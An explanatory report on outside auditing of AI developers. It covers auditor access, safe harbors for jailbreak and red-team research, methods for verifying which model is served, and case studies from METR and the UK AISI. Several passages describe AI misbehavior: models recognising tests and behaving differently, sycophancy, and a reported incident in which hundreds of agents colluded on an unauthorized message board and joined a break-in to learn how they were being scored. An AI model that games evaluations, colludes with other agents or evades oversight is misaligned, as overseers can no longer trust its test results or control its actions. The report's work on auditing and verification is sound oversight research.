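### What developers allow

Developers now give outside testers access to more than the public product, but rarely to the model's internals. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, includes some developers' answers about outside testing before release. OpenAI and Meta said the deepest access they had given was to a helpful-only version or a base model. Google DeepMind said it had given testers a model with the relevant filters off. The questionnaire also listed unrestricted fine-tuning and direct access to activations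 or weights, but none of the three chose those answers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had commissioned no such testing.

Testers also had little time. The longest continuous access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported was between two and three weeks. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with two of Anthropic's 2025 models. With so little time, testers can run existing tests but can seldom build new ones or repeat those that failed. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also capped the number of requests, which makes it harder for testers to rule out rare failures.

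Early access also comes with conditions on publication. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about a released model but requires its approval for publishing results from before the release. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of what testers found. The index found no mention of outside experts reviewing the nine companies' own tests of their flagship models for dangerous abilities.

In one exception, Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, employee-level access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). But competition discourages such access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes companies as increasingly secretive about their data and model designs, which makes black-box methods more attractive to auditors.

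Charnock and colleagues propose giving auditors more access when the stakes are higher. For a minor update, black-box access and a little background information might be enough. A large jump in a model's abilities might call for gray-box access, and a release decision that depends on the test results might call for white-box access and comprehensive information. These levels describe what the auditor receives and are separate from AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence the audit's conclusion deserves.

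### Protecting the developer

Theft of the weights would do a developer the most damage, but auditors can test a model without holding its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the developer gives the auditor a mock version of the model. The auditor writes and debugs tests on the mock version, and the developer runs them on the real model and returns the results. Some risk remains, because someone could reconstruct parts of the model from certain results. The developer therefore has to be able to refuse a request, and a third party has to settle the dispute if the auditor objects. The auditor also has to trust that the developer ran the tests on the right model.

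Auditors can work more freely in a secure room at the developer's offices, where they can examine the weights directly but cannot take them away. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Cryptography may eventually offer another way to give auditors access, for example through secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a computer that can process data without revealing it to the people using the machine. Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate.

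To protect trade secrets, a company can combine a reading room with escorts, expiring accounts, and a log of the files each visitor opens. It could also inspect notes before visitors take them out of the building. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

They also suggest having an AI system summarize or analyze material that is too sensitive to share directly. An auditor could then ask the system whether any internal report contradicts the published safety claims, without reading the reports themselves. But the system might miss a crucial sentence, and if the developer supplies the system, the auditor is relying on the company under audit. The auditor could first test the system on documents with known problems.

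Even with these measures, an auditor who works for several developers could remember what they read at one and pass ideas to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

Hazardous knowledge is harder to contain, because a confidentiality agreement lets a company sue after a leak but doesn't undo the leak. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in gray-box and white-box tests for critical risks, with security clearances for the people involved. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to prove they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and then to receive only the minimum necessary. These are sensible precautions, but if the developer decides what is necessary, the auditor may never learn that an important document exists.

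These safeguards do least to address the objection that audits take up staff time. Several of them add to the work, because somebody has to escort the visitors, prepare the mock model and black out the documents. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the auditors and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. A longer audit can also delay a release, or the model may change so much during the audit that the results no longer apply.

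### Researchers without a contract

Many outside researchers have no agreement with a developer, so they use ordinary accounts, and the terms of service often forbid the research they want to do. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, company policies do not let researchers get around the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (known as jailbreaking), even to assess threats to US national security.

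Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers and described only the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Southen helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a plagiarism problem, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

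Researchers also risk lawsuits under US laws against unauthorized computer access and bypassing copyright protections. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking. Nobody knows how much research this risk prevents. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions with colleagues and acknowledge that their sample leaves out people who never started such research.

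Several companies had already promised not to sue people who looked for security flaws, such as a way into someone else's account. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that these promises mostly did not cover safety research. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue anyone who followed its published research rules, and it would not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Under a technical safe harbor, it would try not to penalize researchers' accounts, let researchers appeal, and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance. In return, researchers would report flaws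 promptly, stay away from other people's data, and keep dangerous details confidential, usually for 90 days. Longpre and colleagues argue that the safe harbor would not help criminals, because protection would depend on what a person had done. It would not prevent criminal prosecution, which is up to governments. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor.

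Researchers who find a flaw need to report it to everyone who can fix it. If a gibberish string defeats the safeguards of four companies' models, telling only one company leaves the other three exposed, and publishing the string immediately exposes all four. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarized a proposal by 34 authors for a central office to handle these reports. Researchers would send it a standard report identifying the system, how to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, how often it occurs. The office would pass the report to every affected company and, after a delay, to the public. Under the proposal, companies would also pay rewards for safety flaws as well as security flaws.

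Developers have adopted some of these ideas. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic safety research after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, though its exact scope remained unclear. Meta now offers rewards that cover catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute. HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programs for other companies, published a safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, grant them limited exemptions from terms of service, and support them if someone else sues them over authorized research. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but doesn't name any company that has adopted the safe harbor.

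CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI selects the members of its own testing network and assigns their work, which in some cases amounts to as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's policy supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company. The policy defines good-faith research as testing solely to identify a reportable vulnerability.

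## Checking that the evidence shown to auditors is true

Even an auditor with extensive access depends on the developer for most of the evidence. The developer chooses which copy of the model to provide, exports the logs and writes the documents. It could make an honest mistake, such as connecting the auditor to last month's version, or deliberately leave things out.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

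In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. It advertised the model's second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. But the version that came second was an experimental one, tuned for conversation, that people could not download, and Meta disclosed this only in the fine print. LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made this clearer. The downloadable version later came 32nd.

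The votes were real, and the ranking was accurate for the experimental version. The mistake was to apply it to a different model.

An auditor can catch this kind of mismatch with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. If a single weight changes, the hash changes completely. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file, so a developer can publish the hash and keep the weights secret. The auditor computes the hash of the model they tested, then has the same program run on a sample of the machines that serve customers. If the hashes match, the weights are identical. The auditor has to watch this happen, because otherwise they would have to trust the developer to report the hash truthfully.

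A hash cannot show how much two models differ. Many companies quantize a model before serving it, which means compressing it by storing each weight with fewer digits. The compressed model may behave almost exactly like the original, but its hash is completely different. A hash of the weights also doesn't cover the filters, instructions and search tools around the model. The auditor can hash those too, but their settings change over time, so the record would soon be out of date.

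A dispute in 2026 concerned whether a test of Claude had been run with all its safeguards active. Testers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics, and 14 percent of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate for Claude was one in three, as NPR (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

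Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle, because a model that answers without searching the web may rely on old training data. In Anthropic's tests for the US midterms, with more than 600 prompts, two Claude models searched the web 92 and 95 percent of the time. But those tests didn't check whether the answers were correct, and the nonprofit's results on the web interface suggest that the choice of interface doesn't explain most of the errors. An auditor could settle this by putting the same questions to both interfaces on the same day. With 200 questions on each, a difference between 33 and 20 percent would usually be clear.

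### Comparing what two models write

An auditor who cannot reach the serving machines can instead compare the two models' outputs. A single reply from each shows little, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and rarely answers the same way twice. The auditor needs many replies from each model and a way to measure how much the two sets differ.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

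MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)]

Here x and x′ are two replies from the reference model, and y and y′ are two replies from the service under test. The function k scores how similar two replies are, and E is the average over many pairs. The formula adds the average similarity within each model's replies and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two models' replies. If the two models are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

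For example, suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the service answers "yes" 90 percent of the time. Let k be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, two service answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and one answer from each matches with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. MMD² is 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08.

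For longer replies, Gao and colleagues compared two texts by counting the positions where they had the same token. Random variation makes the measured value differ from zero even for identical models, so the auditor also needs to know how large it can get by chance. The auditor can estimate this by mixing the two collections, splitting them again at random and recomputing the value, many times over. If the original value is larger than 95 percent of the values from the random splits, the test flags the service.

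Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, by compressing them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as AI-written). Each model continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, about ten times per passage. In the median case, the test had a 77.4 percent chance of detecting an alteration. It was much less likely to detect the mildest compression.

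They then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One of Perplexity's services was about as far from the real Llama model as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo is. The test doesn't identify why a service differs, and the cause could be compression, a watermark or a wrong setting. Liang is a founder of Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

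*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) later found that the method detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time. Programs trained to recognize a model's writing style did no better than guessing at telling compressed models from the originals. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens were stronger evidence, but in March 2025 several providers, including Anthropic, did not supply them.

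An honest service can also fail a test because its settings differ from the reference. It may make the model's word choice more or less random, penalize repetition or add its own instructions, usually without documenting it. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this. The auditor runs the claimed model on their own computer and scores how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. They adjust one setting, the randomness of word choice, to fit the whole batch, and then count the replies that remain very surprising. An honest service's settings tend to shift the scores of all the replies together, while a substitute model produces individual replies that stand out.

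On 26 honest services, the method raised a false alarm at most 6.9 percent of the time. When a service sent only 10 percent of its requests to another model, the method detected this at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests that cost less than 16 cents. In one of the other three settings, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never detected the substitution. On short replies, neither the 2024 test nor a 2025 successor, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ever detected 10 percent substitution once both had to allow for the same range of honest settings.

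API-TAIL requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on models with public weights. For closed models, an outsider can collect replies from the developer's official service and use them as the reference. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this for 16 models, including versions of Claude and GPT, to check companies that resell access. But this method assumes the official service is genuine, which an auditor of the developer is trying to check. That auditor can instead compare replies from the copy they received for testing with replies from an ordinary customer account.

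The known cases of substitution mostly involve resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers and examined three of them closely. Of 24 models on offer, 11 failed an identity test. A supposed Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37 percent of a set of medical questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for the official version. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed test as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of which model was running or what the seller intended. A pass is also limited evidence, since the seller could change the model the next day. These results don't show how often developers misdescribe their own models.

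### Did the company's own tests run as described?

Developers run far more tests than an auditor has time to repeat, so the auditor repeats a sample. This requires the exact version of the model, the test questions, the model's instructions and tools, the number of attempts allowed, and the grading method. If any of these differs from the original test, the result can change considerably. For example, a model will succeed at a hacking task more often with ten attempts than with one, but a report may give only the final percentage.

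Even a faithful repeat of a test will usually give a slightly different number. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to refuse 6 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the auditor repeats the test and finds 11 failures. If the true failure rate was the same both times, each of the 17 failures was equally likely to occur in either run. The auditor would then get 11 or more of them about 17 percent of the time, so the difference is no reason for suspicion. If the auditor had found 19 failures, the chance of getting 19 or more of the 25 would be 0.7 percent, and the developer would need to explain the difference.

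When an auditor repeats a test and gets a lower score than the developer reported, the explanation may be selective reporting. Suppose a model's score on a safety test varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best result, the reported score will be about 3.5 points above the model's average, even though every answer behind it is genuine. The auditor's repeat will usually come out lower, but a single lower score could also be due to chance. The testing software's log would include all five runs, so auditors should draw their sample from the log rather than from the developer's list of results.

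Repeating a test doesn't help if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, as models sometimes do. The developer and the auditor could then get the same reassuring result and both be wrong about how the model behaves in ordinary use.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if some unsafe models recognize the test. Suppose an auditor starts with a 10 percent suspicion that a model is unsafe. A safe model always passes the test, and an unsafe one passes 5 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.6 percent. But if half of all unsafe models would recognize the test and pass it, the chance after a pass is about 5.5 percent, nearly ten times as high. More questions of the same kind would hardly reduce that chance. The auditor needs evidence from outside the test, such as records of what the model did in ordinary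 use.

### Are there models or training runs that nobody mentioned?

Auditors can't use hashing or repetition to check something they don't know exists, but a large hidden training run should leave a gap in the computing records. Auditors can look for such gaps by reconciling these records, much as accountants reconcile a company's books with its bank statements.

The auditor first establishes how many chips the company had, using purchase records, rental invoices and counts at data centers. The auditor multiplies this number by the hours in the period to get the total capacity, then subtracts what the company says it used for training, research, serving customers and maintenance, and examines what remains.

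Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and the audit covers 90 days. The capacity is 100,000 × 90 × 24, or 216 million chip-hours. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations per second, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 in an hour. A training run of 10^26 operations, the usual threshold in US laws, would take about 69 million chip-hours, nearly a third of the total, and would be hard to overlook. If the records account for 97 percent of the capacity, the unexplained 3 percent is enough for about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

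If the records are accurate, the auditor can rule out a hidden training run of that size within those 90 days, but not the training of a smaller model or further training of an existing one. Further training can change a model's behavior a great deal and needs far less computing power.

The auditor needs to check the categories as well as the total. If the company attributes 80 million chip-hours to serving customers, the auditor can compare that figure with the number of requests the company billed and with electricity records. Brundage and colleagues reserve full accounting of this kind for their two highest assurance levels, which are not yet feasible.

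Researchers are working on tools that would rely less on the company's own records. The program of the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting on verifying AI development, covered physical sensors and recomputation. In recomputation, a checker repeats part of a computation to see whether the result matches the recorded one. An auditor could check a few steps of a training run this way without repeating the whole run.

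### Can a developer prove a claim without revealing the model?

Some checks would be easier if the developer could prove a fact about its model while keeping the weights secret. There are two approaches to this, one based on special hardware and one on mathematics.

In hardware attestation, a chip reports what software it is running. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads and signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The auditor checks the signature to confirm that the report came from a genuine chip, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. A company can also keep its model's weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to machines whose hashes match. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a scheme of this kind that Anthropic published with the security firm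 Pattern Labs in June 2025. Anthropic called the scheme only a sketch.

Attestation slows a model down much less than a mathematical proof does, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. According to noze, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the threats its H100 chips are meant to protect against. This matters in an audit because the developer, or a cloud company it pays, has physical access to the chips. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation works only on certain chips, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

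Cryptographic proofs let auditors check which model produced a reply without trusting a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. For each reply, it computes a proof that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and a false proof has a negligible chance of passing. If the proof reveals nothing else about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof.

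Such proofs used to be far too slow for language models. Gao and colleagues cited a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model. The table compares three later systems.

| System | Model | Proving speed | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run of the model | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one GPU | 135 MiB | No |
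| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU | 18.8 MB | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which proposes a much faster method that checks only some of the values inside the model and reveals some of the weights. The other figures come from Solberg (2026), in *Sable*.

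Sable is already cheap enough for an audit. A proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for 1,000 such requests would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours. At that price, proofs for 100 million conversations a day would cost $6.4 million daily. Solberg intends the current version for auditors and for models with public weights. With a closed model, the proofs would leak the weights after about 20,000 uses.

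Anthropic released FlashProve, its prototype for proving which model produced an output, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money, and suggests that such proofs could also help to verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that producing a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model. By default, a proof covers only one token, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser criterion. Computer-checked proofs establish that FlashProve's method is sound, but its developers have only tested the program that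 implements it.

Both systems' proofs also cover a slightly different model from the one companies serve. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies with the hardware and with how many requests a machine handles at once. The proofs need exact whole numbers, so the developer has to convert the model first. In Solberg's tests, the most likely token from the converted Qwen2.5 differed from the original's at 13.7 percent of positions. FlashProve's version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the original at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. A company could avoid this mismatch by serving the converted model to everyone, but it would have to accept any loss of quality.

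Song proposes leaving the original model unchanged and proving only a random sample of its calculations, within a tolerance for rounding. Under the default settings, the guarantee allows just under half of the computation to be wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would require about 6.6 times as many samples. In Song's fullest demonstration, one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

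If Meta had published a commitment to the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, and LMArena had required proofs, the experimental version could not have taken part under the same name. But a valid proof shows only which model produced a reply, so the reply may still be dangerous or wrong. The proof covers the company's filters only if the company includes them in the computation.

Proofs about training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports results for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving one 512-token challenge took 16 to 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. The developer must also commit to the weights, which took a little over two minutes per billion parameters, or about half an hour for the largest model. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so at these speeds they could prove only a tiny sample of a training run.

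## What outside assessments of AI developers have found

Outside assessors have so far taken far more on trust than the methods described above would require. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that third-party assessments were mostly voluntary and one-off, and that most relied on public information and publicly available products. Developers that shared non-public information usually did so under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely saw, and they could strongly influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor published. Even the best assessments reached only the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels.

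*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) examines 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish about new models. Developers had run 68 percent of these evaluations internally, and the same few outside bodies appeared across different developers' cards.

In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, lists 15 reports it has produced on models' abilities since March 2023. It produced 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three without the developers, and they covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. If a company keeps its weights private and declines to take part, outside assessors can test at most its public product. METR has also said it never meant to claim to have audited anything.

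### Two developers test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results in August. They tested the models through the ordinary developer interfaces, with some of the outer safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than Claude did, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most tests. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI found that the Claude models made few errors in one test of factual accuracy because they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions.

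A competitor has the skill to find faults and no reason to be lenient to win more work. But it sells a rival product and developed its tests on its own models, so a difference in scores may partly reflect how well the tests suit each model. The exchange covered model behavior in artificial situations, not either company's security or decisions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic gave METR greater internal access for a review of its report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR interviewed staff. METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the argument, and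 both organizations revised their texts as a result. METR acknowledged that its practices would not have been adequate if a developer had tried to manipulate the review.

METR had the unredacted draft, so it could judge whether the hidden passages mattered to the argument, which readers of the redacted version could not do. Anthropic gave METR the same kind of access for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in March 2026 METR (2026) judged that the report generally represented the evidence clearly.

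Two months later METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report. Anthropic had argued in February that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) replied that the evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

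METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. A one-line verdict would have recorded METR's agreement but not the weakness of Anthropic's argument.

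METR published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can see what the review changed. Anthropic's argument relied on internal tests and monitoring that it had not published, so some of the evidence is unavailable to readers. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

### The OpenAI agent incident

METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, published in August, examined what agents had actually done rather than using a test to predict how they might behave. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test they were taking, rather than to steal the answers.

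The evidence for the counts is stronger than the evidence for the motive, because a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts. The agreed scope also excluded how the behavior arose in training, which a developer would most need to understand to prevent it from recurring.

OpenAI and Anthropic both later reported slowing reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, to improve safety. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says these decisions followed a series of incidents. METR's investigation may have had little influence on the decisions. In a September letter published by the House of Commons (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs its science committee, asked the UK's AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

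### Government testing in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models from several companies. On December 1, 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for safely testing hacking ability. Both OpenAI models took control of the simulated company's network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities.

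The institute disclosed three features of the test that limit what readers can conclude from this result. It ran the models with their safeguards off, so it measured what they can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The network had no active defenders, and an alert security team might have stopped the attack. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. This made the test easier by an unknown amount and weakens the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol if that model did not have the same advantage.

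### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

The most in-depth published assessment of a developer's internal work concerns whether AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. If it is, each generation of models could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to test them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to investigate.

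METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. It could not freely explore the company's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

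METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

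That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. When METR changed how it analyzed the data, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In the first case, the true acceleration at Anthropic would be below 1.9.

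METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, meaning the increase in the rate of progress rather than all progress. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 9 points a year. AI would account for about 7 of those points, and the other 12 points of yearly growth would have happened without it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but it thought that factors besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

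The range of estimates is public, so readers can see that "about twice" depends on choices in the analysis. They can also compare the claimed trend with public test scores for released models. But they would need Anthropic's internal records to confirm how unreleased models scored or to rule out other causes, and outsiders cannot repeat the interviews.

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, which shows readers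 roughly how much is missing but not what it contains.

Other experts cannot weigh the hidden evidence themselves, which matters more because that evidence was ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have weighed it differently. It is also unclear which conclusion would have served Anthropic's interests. Rapid progress may alarm regulators, but it may also appeal to investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public.

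METR's access let it correct a public claim. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report acknowledging that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Roughly two" would have described that number more informatively than "less than two".

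The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But it found that the August report understated the acceleration and that the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not to what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have had some influence, but Anthropic did not say so.

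### Disputes over the terms of access

Two weeks before METR published, Aswad (2026) questioned in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in September that outside evaluators work inside frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish what they found. The company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable.

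That exception did not satisfy two critics interviewed for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already lost on safety. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expected redactions to be a political and commercial question. Both also worried that evaluators given a desk and a badge at the company might come to see its staff as friends and find it hard to criticize them.

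The METR case supports part of this criticism. Anthropic did not suppress the conclusion or METR's remarks about the August report. But a company can follow the rule against removing unfavorable findings and still remove most of the evidence that would let others judge those findings.

The dispute then reached the UK Parliament. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not share the missing material, because it could help other developers move faster. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that he recognized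 the case against publication, but argued that Anthropic could still share the material confidentially with a committee. He asked for a copy by December 11.

Byrne's distinction is sound, since a few legislators bound by confidentiality are not competitors. Anthropic could still object that every extra copy increases the chance of a leak. As a compromise, a second group of experts could read the unredacted report on Anthropic's premises and publish only whether they agreed with METR.

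More than 100 researchers and practitioners had called for something similar in September, when they signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted all frontier AI companies to bring in several evaluation organizations and let them report where they disagree. They also wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and do no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR took no payment and disclosed its terms. But it was only one organization, and Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

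### What companies did with the findings

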